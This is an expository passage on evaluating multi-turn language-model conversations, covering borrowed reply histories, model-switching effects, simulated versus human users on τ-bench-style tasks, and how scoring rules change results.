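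Unresolved references often arise even when the model has made no error. Of these references, 37.0% arose because the model gave a different but correct answer to an open question, and another 13.6% because the dataset's answer contained extra information that the next question relied on. Keeping the dataset's questions while using the model's own answers as the history therefore penalises a system for correct answers that differ from the dataset's. The 23% figure also comes from the most accurate of the four systems, so the others probably had more invalid questions.

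A current assistant could at least reply that it hasn't named any song. That would be sensible, but a scorer that compares the reply with the dataset's answer would mark it wrong.

Li and colleagues tried to repair the questions automatically. A program worked out what each pronoun or phrase such as "the festival" referred to, once with the reference history and once with the model's own. If the two results differed, it put the name from the reference history into the question. It flagged 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. It rewrote 68% of those invalid questions correctly, so it fixed about half of all the invalid questions (0.72 × 0.68 = 49%). One failed rewrite turned "Did they arrest him for doing this?" into a question ending in "for doing pulled?"

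The repairs changed the four scores by between −1.4 and +0.7 points. Many invalid questions remained unrepaired, so these small changes don't show that the invalid questions had little effect on the scores.

Repairing the questions brought the test somewhat closer to human judgment. For each passage and each pair of systems, the researchers checked whether an automatic test gave the same winner as the live conversations. In most pairs, the repaired version matched the human result more often than the other automatic tests did, but always on fewer than 70% of passages. Surprisingly, it usually did better than a version that replaced the invalid questions with self-contained ones written by people. The human-written questions were longer and added new details. For example, one question asked whether "he" played any other notable matches. The rewrite added the player's name and the date of a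 match to exclude, and the model then got it wrong. Rewriting a question to stand alone can change how hard it is, as it did with the condensed follow-ups in MT-Eval.

### Good earlier answers as free examples

A reference history avoids invalid questions, but it may also help the model. Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this about their own benchmark, *CONFETTI*, which tests whether assistants call the right software tools in 109 conversations. Human annotators wrote both sides of each conversation. At each point where the assistant should call a tool, the model receives the approved conversation so far, including earlier calls and their results. They chose this design because simulated users can make errors that obscure the model's performance, and prewritten user messages penalise any model that takes a different path.

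They warn in their limitations section that approved earlier turns can work as examples and inflate scores later in the conversation. For instance, an earlier call might show the date format a tool expects. They suspected this when Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer conversations. They did not run each model with its own earlier replies, so the warning remains a hypothesis in their paper. The apparent improvement is also weak evidence, since only 25 test examples had 11 or more user messages, and a score near 33% on 25 examples has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points.

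In one part of CONFETTI, approved earlier steps are exactly what the test needs. Some requests take several calls in a row, and the score for such a chain is the product of the scores for its calls, each made after the correct earlier ones. For two calls,

P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right | first right)

The second factor concerns only cases in which the first call was right, so it should be measured with a correct history, as long as there is essentially one correct way to make the first call. For the same reason, reference histories can be used in a test that counts only flawless conversations, but not in one that gives credit for recovering from an error.

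Role-play results show the inflation that CONFETTI only warns about. *RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had models play 80 characters, from historical figures to invented ones, in conversations with about 20 or more prewritten user messages. Each model normally continues from its own replies, but *RMTBench* also tested five models on conversations in which ChatGPT-4o had written all the earlier replies. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged across the seven scoring criteria and the two languages, English and Chinese.

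| Model | Own history | ChatGPT-4o's history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.2 | 81.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.7 | 79.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.8 | 77.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 | 73.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5 | 74.3 | 6.8 |

Models scored an average of 4.2 points higher when the earlier replies were written by someone else, and the lowest-scoring models gained the most. This narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 12.7 points to 7.6, and Qwen2.5-7B moved slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B.

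One criterion shows how this can happen. It measures whether the model stays in character when users try to make it admit to being an AI. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68.5 on it in English with its own history and 81.5 with ChatGPT-4o's. For this criterion, the judge sees only the character profile, the user's message and the reply, so the history can't have affected the score directly and the reply itself must have changed. Either the model had better examples to follow, or it no longer had a slip of its own to stay consistent with. As in MT-Eval, replacing a model's replies with better ones both adds good examples and removes the model's own mistakes.

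### Nine models finishing one another's conversations

One borrowed history can show that authorship matters, but not whether the effect belongs to the author, the model that continues, or the combination. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every combination of nine models. Model A writes all the replies except the last, and model B writes the last one. The effect of the switch is

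Δ(A→B) = Q(B | hA) − Q(B | hB)

where hA and hB are the histories that A and B produce from the same user messages. It is the second bracket in the earlier split of the score difference between models M and N.

The researchers, most of them at the British bank NatWest, studied this because products change models in the middle of a conversation when a provider upgrades one, software routes a request elsewhere, or a service fails. A deployed model therefore sometimes has to continue a conversation that includes another model's replies. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studies similar swaps in AI agents that shop, plan trips and search the web over several sessions.

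The experiments used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, CoQA and Multi-IF. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score is the F1 of the last answer. In Multi-IF, each of three user messages adds requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A conversation passes only if it meets all the accumulated requirements.

On Multi-IF, switching models changed the pass rate by between −7.6 points (GPT-5-nano followed by Claude Haiku 4.5) and +13.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed by GPT-5-nano). On CoQA, the effects stayed within about 4.5 points in either direction. Each benchmark had 72 switches. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 18 of them on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA, compared with about four expected by chance on each.

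CoQA's passage stays in the transcript, so the last model could check every earlier answer against it. Khraishi and colleagues infer that models sometimes accept earlier answers, for instance about whom "she" refers to, without rechecking the passage. They also suggest that models from the same family share conventions that make switches smoother, because switches among three GPT-5 models made little difference on CoQA. Their Multi-IF results are evidence against this, since GPT-5-nano scored 9.6 points higher when GPT-5-mini had written the earlier replies and 10.6 points higher when GPT-5.2 had.

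### Prefix influence and suffix susceptibility

Seventy-two separate effects are hard to use, so the researchers looked for a simpler pattern. They fitted

Δ(A→B) = μ + αA + βB + error

where μ is the average effect of a switch. The term αA, which they call prefix influence, is how much better or worse than average other models do after A's replies. The term βB, suffix susceptibility, is how much more or less than average B gains from histories it didn't write.

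Nine of the Multi-IF effects, in percentage points, show how the split works:

| First replies by | Last reply by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Last reply by Gemini 3 Flash | Last reply by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | +4.5 | −1.0 | −7.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +8.1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| Column average | +6.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

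In this small matrix, μ is 1.5. GPT-5-nano's prefix influence is its row average minus μ, which is −2.9, and Claude Haiku's suffix susceptibility is its column average minus μ, which is −4.0. Adding both to μ gives a predicted effect of 1.5 − 2.9 − 4.0 = −5.4 for GPT-5-nano followed by Claude Haiku. The measured effect was −7.6, so the remaining 2.2 points of the loss are specific to this pair or due to chance.

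On the full matrices, the two terms predict about 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF, even for pairs left out of the fit. Part of this accuracy comes from calculating every effect in a column by subtracting the same baseline, B's score with its own history. If that baseline is low by chance, all eight effects in the column go up together, which appears in the fit as high susceptibility. Leaving out one pair at a time doesn't correct for this, because the other pairs in the column share the baseline.

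A low baseline can also have a real cause, and GPT-5-nano's probably does. Its Multi-IF score rose by 6 to 13 points whichever other model wrote the earlier replies, so "susceptible" is an odd word for it. Its own first two replies seem to hold it back. Khraishi and colleagues also point out that a result partly reflects how well the first model met the early requirements, so some of GPT-5-nano's gain may come from the other model's work.

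Earlier replies from another model can raise a model's score even when that other model isn't strong. Qwen2.5-72B passed 34.3% of the conversations alone and GPT-5-nano passed 33.3%, but when Qwen wrote the first two replies and GPT-5-nano wrote the last, they passed 45.5%. Perhaps Qwen writes better early replies and GPT-5-nano writes better final ones.

### What this does to a ranking

A benchmark with a fixed history uses one row of the full matrix. The table gives Multi-IF pass rates for seven of the nine models, first with each model's own early replies and then with the same borrowed replies for every model.

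| Model that writes the last reply | After its own replies | After GPT-5-nano's | After Qwen2.5-72B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 49.0 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.5 | 42.9 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.9 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 33.3 | 33.3 | 45.5 |

GPT-5-nano ranks last when the earlier replies are its own but matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they are Qwen's. Gemini 2.5 Flash trails Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7 points in the first column and leads it in the other two. Each rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the exact ranking is unreliable. GPT-5-nano's 12-point gain, however, is well beyond chance.

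The additive formula also has a consequence for benchmark design. Moving B's baseline to the other side gives

Q(B | hA) = Q(B | hB) + μ + αA + βB + error

When every model continues A's conversations, αA shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, while βB differs between models and does change it. If the formula held exactly, the ranking would depend on whether models continued their own conversations or borrowed ones, but not on the author of the borrowed ones.

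In practice, who wrote the earlier replies matters somewhat. GPT-5-nano moves from a tie for last place to a tie for third depending on whether those replies are its own or Qwen's. The formula can't cover that case because it applies only to replies borrowed from another model. For pairs of different models, the formula's predictions are off by up to 4.4 points, but with 200 conversations, much of that could be noise. A small effect would also fit the TurnWiseEval results. Graf and colleagues found almost the same ranking when the intermediate replies were weaker, although they tested only closely related models.

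Prefix influence and suffix susceptibility would be most useful if they carried over between benchmarks, because a tester could then measure them once. Across nine models, prefix influence correlated at about 0.6 between CoQA and Multi-IF, and suffix susceptibility at only about 0.2. With so few models, even 0.6 could easily be due to chance. A model that performs well on one task when someone else wrote the earlier replies may not do so on another.

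### A better and a worse version of the same history

Conversation histories written by different models differ in many ways at once, including length, format, facts and plot. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to vary only the quality of the writing. They rewrote the character's replies in five real role-play conversations of more than 20 rounds, producing a better and a worse version of each and leaving every user message unchanged. The better version is specific and vivid, while the worse one is generic, repetitive and sometimes shorter. Both versions had to keep the same events, facts and promises, and the worse one could not contain planted errors or break character.

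Four models then wrote the character's next reply at 20 points in each conversation, which gives 100 replies per model and version. These replies never became part of the history, so a bad reply could not affect later ones. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5.

| Model | After the better history | After the worse history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
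| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| Average | 4.64 | 4.30 | 0.33 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the better history and below it after the worse one. Critics of fixed histories worry about such reversals, but Gemini's lead after the worse history is only 0.01. Over 100 replies, that is about one rating point, so scoring a single reply differently could erase it. The more interesting result is that DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell nearly six times as much as GPT-5.1's, which suggests that some models match the quality of the preceding text much more closely than others.

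Zhu and colleagues also report that the better history raised scores by 0.21 relative to the original conversation and the worse one lowered them by 0.13. These figures are hard to interpret because the four models never continued the original version. Instead, the researchers compare every model to that version's one shared set of 100 replies, which average 4.43. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above that average even after the worse history, which presumably didn't help it, so it may write better than whatever produced the shared replies. The clean comparison is between the better and worse versions, because the same models continued both at the same points.

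Even that difference of 0.33 comes from conditions that made a difference easier to find. The rewriting prompt specified text that would earn high or low marks on qualities such as fluency, rich vocabulary and engagement, and the judge scored the new replies on those same qualities. The 100 replies per version also come from only five conversations, so they are far from independent. No model continued a conversation containing its own earlier replies, so the experiment shows that the quality of a borrowed history affects scores, but not whether using borrowed histories makes scores too high or too low overall.

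### A changed reply or a changed judge

The judge read the history as well as the reply, so a good history might have improved the replies or made the judge more generous toward the same replies. To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues kept the replies the same and swapped the histories shown to the judge. Each average below covers 400 replies.

| History shown to the judge | Reply written after the worse history | Reply written after the better history |
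|---|---|---|
| Better | 3.85 | 4.64 |
| Worse | 4.30 | 4.50 |

The effect of the reply is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two rows:

[(4.64 − 3.85) + (4.50 − 4.30)] / 2 = (0.79 + 0.20) / 2 ≈ 0.49

The effect of the history on the judge is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two columns:

[(3.85 − 4.30) + (4.64 − 4.50)] / 2 = (−0.45 + 0.14) / 2 ≈ −0.16

The two add up to the original difference of 0.33. On average, the better history made the judge slightly harsher, and the whole gain came from the replies themselves. The signs are the same for all four models. Zhu and colleagues attribute the harshness to contrast, since a weak reply looks worse after good writing.

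These averages combine quite different results. Replies written after the better history score 0.79 higher than those written after the worse one when the judge sees the better history, but only 0.20 higher when it sees the worse one. Showing the judge the better history instead of the worse one lowers the scores of replies written after the worse history by 0.45 and raises those of replies written after the better history by 0.14.

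A mismatch between reply and history explains this pattern about as well as contrast does. In two of the four cells, the reply follows a history it wasn't written for, so it may switch style abruptly or refer to a detail missing from the text the judge sees. Either could lower the score, because the rubric covers coherence and the character's voice. The two matching cells average 4.47 and the two mismatched ones about 4.18, a difference of roughly 0.3. Both explanations predict a low score for a weak reply after a good history, so these four scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

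The replies written after the better history scored higher whichever history the judge saw, so the models did write better after it. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the two estimates differ widely and 0.49 is only their midpoint. Showing the judge only the character profile and the last user message would give a third estimate without any mismatch in the earlier replies, but the judge would miss contradictions with earlier events.

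### User messages written for another model

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, separates the user's messages from the assistant's replies in a borrowed conversation. Its simulated user reacts to the assistant while working through a planned series of requests. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees plans a partnership with a coffee shop and keeps adding to it, with daily deliveries at 6 a.m., catering, an online store and subscription boxes. In the last message, the owner asks for a rollout plan, and the assistant passes only if it points out that the bakery can't do all this.

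The researchers looked for scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own live conversation. They then gave the model that had failed, the target, material from the other model's conversation. In one version, the target got only the recorded user messages and wrote all the replies itself. In the other, it got everything up to the last reply and wrote only that reply. They also ran the reverse, where the target had passed and the material came from a model that had failed. As a control, they gave models recorded material from their own earlier runs.

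| Material from the other model | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changed results in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Complete conversation | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

About half of the results changed even when the target wrote every reply itself, so the recorded user messages must have carried much of the first model's influence. For example, if that model had asked the baker about staffing, the baker's answer would tell the target about the staff shortage, which the target might never have asked about. Letting each model write its own replies therefore doesn't make a benchmark neutral if it replays the same recorded user messages to every model, even when those messages still make sense. The messages may be easier or harder to answer well because of what another model wrote before them.

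The percentages apply only to scenarios on which two models had already disagreed, so they don't mean that half of all results would change. Borderline scenarios are probably overrepresented among these, and some of the changes would have happened in any rerun. The low control rates suggest that rerun variation explains only a small part of the changes, provided that the control scenarios were equally borderline.

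Changes of this kind go in both directions, so averages can hide them. In a separate comparison on 200 matched cases, *TurnFlow* reports pass rates of 36.5% in live conversation, 35.0% with recorded user messages and 32.5% with a complete fixed history. The largest difference is eight cases, but this doesn't show that the three methods are nearly interchangeable, because similar pass rates can come from different sets of passed scenarios.

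Some benchmarks use both methods. In Hy-MultiTurn, Ye and colleagues fix the earlier replies in two of the six kinds of task and let models continue from their own in the other four. This lets them choose the method that suits each task, but the overall score then combines two different quantities, Q(M | hA) and Q(M | hM). If a model writes poor early replies, as GPT-5-nano seems to do on Multi-IF, those replies would lower its score in the four kinds of task where it continues from them, but not in the other two.

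## Simulated users compared with people

When a simulated user replies live, the tested model does not have to answer messages written for a different model. But the simulated user is also a language model, and it can forget part of its task, volunteer too much information or accept a bad answer. These mistakes change the assistant's score even though the assistant is no better or worse.

### A live test step by step

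*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for many later tests, including tau2-bench. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The assistant, called an agent because it can act through software tools, looks up and changes orders or bookings, following a written company policy. GPT-4 plays the user, with instructions that the agent never sees. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

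The simulator opens with a request in its own words. The two then take turns as in other live tests, except that the agent can call tools before it replies. The simulator receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The conversation ends when the simulator sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions. A program then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the user needed.

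The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle would save Mei $54.04 and the exchanges would save her $41.64, so the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else and mention both amounts. The conversation can reach that result in any way, and no judge model has to rate the conversation's quality.

This check is only fair if the simulator plays Mei correctly. If it didn't ask about both amounts, a competent agent might never mention $41.64 and would fail. If the instructions didn't name a payment method, the simulator might choose a different one in each run, and only one method would match the expected database. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running every shop task at least 40 times and checking the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

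Some errors remained. In one run of the shop tasks, GPT-4o failed 40 of 115, and Yao and colleagues traced four of these failures to typos or ambiguities in the user's instructions. Counting all four as passes would raise its score from 65.2% to 68.7%. They read only the failures, so their audit can't measure how often the simulator helped an agent pass. They also blamed the agent for a failure in which it recommended the wrong lamp and the simulated user agreed without checking the lamp's features. A careful customer might have caught the agent's mistake.

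### The same tasks with people in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the user. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the order of the lowest three is uncertain, but the nine-point gap between the two Claude models is about three standard errors. Sonnet 4.5 may simulate users better, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

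The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the user in 18 of the tasks. These included three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks GPT-4o never solved in five runs with a simulated user to tasks it always solved, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With American participants, the average was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the differences at individual levels were larger. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where the simulated rate was 0%, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated rate was 60%.

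Some of the underestimation on hard tasks comes from the way the researchers sorted them. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has about a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵). Some of the "0%" tasks probably scored that low by chance and would have scored higher in a rerun with the same simulator. The overestimation at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, although it comes from only three tasks.

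The agent's success rate also differed between groups of English speakers. The table shows the rate, in percent, with white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 |

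The overall gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group in the right-hand column had only 22 people, so its figure is the least certain. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, success was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and differences between countries were not statistically significant. A benchmark that reports one simulated success rate can't be right for both American groups and doesn't show that they differ.

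Conversations with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. People misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them. An assistant has to cope with such users, but some of these lapses may come from the experiment itself, because someone playing an assigned customer has less reason to remember every item than someone returning their own purchases.

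### Disclosure, clarification and pushback

In the largest comparison, 451 people in the United States and 31 simulators talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2, across all 165 τ-bench tasks (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). The table shows some of the differences. UserLM-8B is a small model trained specifically to imitate users.

| Behavior | People | Simulated users |
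|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
| Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | UserLM-8B 4.8 |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8B 3.0% |
| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B 10.6% |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1% |

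In one task, the agent asked the customer for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking.

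These examples illustrate a tendency to cooperate with an agent that is making errors. The percentages are weaker evidence of this tendency because Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted particular words and phrases in all user messages, not only in those that followed an error.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It was lower with the four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, probably because those models couldn't follow the task instructions. The rate with people may be a little high because an automatic check removed conversations in which the participant had played the role poorly, and some real customers are just as careless.

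Prompting a simulated user to sound more like a person did not make its results more like those of real users, at least for the one simulator and prompt tested. Simulated users volunteer more and complain less than people, which might explain why agents do better with them, so the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, ask questions and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of its words in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%, and the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, over twice the human rate, and the average gap in success rate between simulated and real users, measured across groups of similarly difficult tasks, grew from 18 to 29 points.

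Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the same pattern. Its average gap in success was 8.1 points, no larger than the gap between two batches of participants, but it ranked fourth from the bottom on the researchers' overall index of resemblance to people. Four of the index's six parts measure behavior, including how often a user types dashes. Benchmark designers who need accurate success rates should check them directly rather than rely on this index.

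### Simulated ratings and simulated trust

Some tests also use the simulator or another model to rate the conversation. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its scores were higher than theirs by 55% of the rating scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for task success.

Human ratings don't reliably show whether an agent did its job either. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the check, such as rejecting a valid alternative solution, but a customer can also easily miss that a refund went to the wrong card. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations. Of the 40 they found satisfying,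 57.5% had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). A benchmark should therefore report satisfaction and task success separately.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested a simpler user judgment: whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. They repeated Rel-A.I., an earlier study of 50 people, with language models as participants. Each participant sees a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", before deciding. The original study published the share of people who relied on the AI for each of five subjects and three levels of certainty.

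The best model, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 points on average across these 15 rates. When the AI gave confident answers about college mathematics, people relied on it in 90.1% of their decisions, compared with 43.2% for the model. Mistral Small was better at ranking the 15 conditions, with a correlation of 0.84, mainly because both it and people trusted confident answers more than hesitant ones.

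The simulation's estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5 points. Assuming no difference between subjects would give an error of 4.6 points, so the simulation was less accurate for this purpose than using no simulation. The result concerns open models of up to 72 billion parameters and a single decision with no conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about current simulators.

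### Why use simulators for comparisons

Testing agents with people is slow. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, completing the 115 shop tasks once would take about 18 hours per agent. In 2024, GPT-4 could play the user for $0.23 per task, or about $26 for the whole set. It can also repeat a task 40 times with no memory of earlier attempts, and it gets the same instructions for every agent.

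A simulator can also be useful for comparing agents even if it gives the wrong success rate. Write the success of agent m with simulator s as

S(m, s) = P(m) + b(s) + e(m, s)

where P(m) is the agent's success with people, b(s) is how much easier or harder the simulator is on average, and e(m, s) is the part specific to that pair. Comparing two agents with the same simulator removes b(s) but not e(m, s). For example, a user who volunteers every detail at the start takes away the advantage of an agent that asks good questions. The two studies with τ-bench participants can't measure this, because each gave people only one agent.

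### Do rankings survive a change of simulator?

Chen, Li and colleagues tested four agents with three simulators on 100 *TurnFlow* scenarios. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Simulator | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 38 | 34 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43 | 36 | 33 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44 | 34 | 33 | 29 |

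The order is the same in every row, and no agent's score moves by more than four points. Gemini gains no special advantage from a Gemini simulator. But GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from four points to one, so a slightly different set of scenarios could reverse their order. This is also a favorable case, because a fixed program decides what the simulated user does next and the language model only interprets the replies and writes the messages.

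*HAS-Bench* (2026) reported larger changes. GPT-4.1 passed between 16 and 24 of 60 tasks (26.7% to 40.0%), depending on which of four models played the user. In the benchmark's main comparison, between a baseline setting and another way of involving the user, the difference had the same direction with all four user models.

Bodhwani and colleagues reran 25 agent configurations with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user. A judge model's ranking of the agents correlated with their success at 0.94 with the original simulator and 0.93 with GPT-5.4. They take this as evidence that the ranking survived the change, but each figure compares the judge with outcomes under one simulator, so both could be high even if the agents ranked differently under the two. In a separate test of 12 versions of one agent, average success fell from 32% to 21% when GPT-5.4 replaced Sonnet. The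 judge was also much less reliable for similar agents. It preferred the less successful agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten points, compared with 0.9% of other pairs.

Even when simulators agree with each other, people might rank the agents differently. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) come closest to settling this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They used records of real users working with nine agents on web apps, games and similar projects. A judge model labeled each user reaction, for example as acceptance or a correction, and they used the labels from about 1,000 conversations per agent to build a reference ranking. Six simulators then replayed 351 other real sessions with the agents.

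The simulator that best reproduced the ranking reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, it ordered 30 pairs correctly and six incorrectly. The simulator with the best overall score, which also counts resemblance to real users, reached 0.44, or ten pairs in the wrong order. These error rates may be acceptable for a first selection among many agents, but not for choosing between the top two.

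Some replays show how a bad simulator can help an agent. In one, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In a programming task, a simulated user told the agent exactly which lines of code to fix, while the real user had only complained that the program was "just like not updating".

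Existing quality checks miss many such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten, such as ending too early, accepting broken work or favoring one agent. Three earlier sets of checks each detected five or six, and none detected favoritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. The team's own checks detected all ten, but the team designed them after finding these gaps.

### What to fix and disclose

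A benchmark with a simulated user should treat the simulator as part of the test and keep it the same for every model compared.

| Item | What to fix and publish |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version. Providers retire models, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, so the benchmark should also keep the transcripts. |
| Prompt | The full text, including any persona. In *Lost in Simulation*, asking for fewer polite phrases moved 11 of 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, though some would probably have moved in any rerun. |
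| Temperature | Separate values for the user and the agent, with the number of runs. τ-bench used 1 for the user and 0 for the agent. |
| Disclosure rule | Which facts the user volunteers, which it gives only when asked, and what it says when its instructions contain no answer. |
| Stopping rule | Who ends the conversation, the maximum length, and how a conversation that reaches it is scored. |
| Audited error rate | The share of conversations in which the simulator broke its instructions, from a random sample of both passes and failures, for each tested model. |
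| Human comparison sample | The tasks, the participants' backgrounds, any conversations removed, and the results beside the simulated ones. |

The rule for how quickly a simulated user reveals information strongly affects what the test measures. The simulator in the sharding experiments revealed at most one detail per message, while τ-bench mostly leaves the pace to the language model simulating the user. Both approaches are valid, but an agent that does well with one may do badly with the other.

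If an audit of 100 randomly chosen conversations finds no simulator errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. That is low enough to support a ten-point difference between two models, but not a two-point one. Separate error rates for each model matter because simulator errors distort a ranking more when they occur mostly with one model than when they occur equally often with all models.

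The human sample can be much smaller than the benchmark. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people complete a subset that covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks. The human study should include at least two of the agents being compared, preferably ones with similar scores, because simulators are most likely to rank those pairs in the wrong order.

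## Scoring, statistics and settings that make a result repeatable

Two laboratories can test the same model on the same conversations with the same simulated user and still publish different scores. One may score only the last reply while the other scores every reply. They may also use different judges, or only one may delete the model's earlier reasoning before each request.

### One reply, every reply or the whole conversation

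Suppose a conversation has six replies that can each be right or wrong. The table shows what three common scoring rules make of it.

| What goes wrong | Last reply only | Average of all replies | Whole conversation must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mistake in reply 2, corrected in reply 3 | 100 | 83 | 0 |
| One mistake in reply 2, carried through to reply 6 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Five separate mistakes, in replies 2 to 6 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
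| One mistake in reply 6 | 0 | 83 | 0 |

Scoring only the last reply rewards a model that recovers, however badly it did earlier. An average over all replies favors steady work, but one mistake repeated in five replies lowers the score as much as five separate mistakes. Sinha and colleagues avoided this in their running-total test by scoring only the change from the previous total. That works when a program can calculate what should follow from a wrong reply, which is rarely possible with an essay or a travel plan. A simpler remedy is to publish both the average and the turn at which each conversation first went wrong.

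Counting a conversation as correct only if every reply is correct suits tasks in which any mistake is serious, but the score then depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a model gets 60 of 1,200 replies wrong across 200 conversations of six replies each, so that its average accuracy per reply is 95%. The share of flawless conversations is also 95% if every reply in ten conversations is wrong, but only 70% if the mistakes fall in 60 different conversations.

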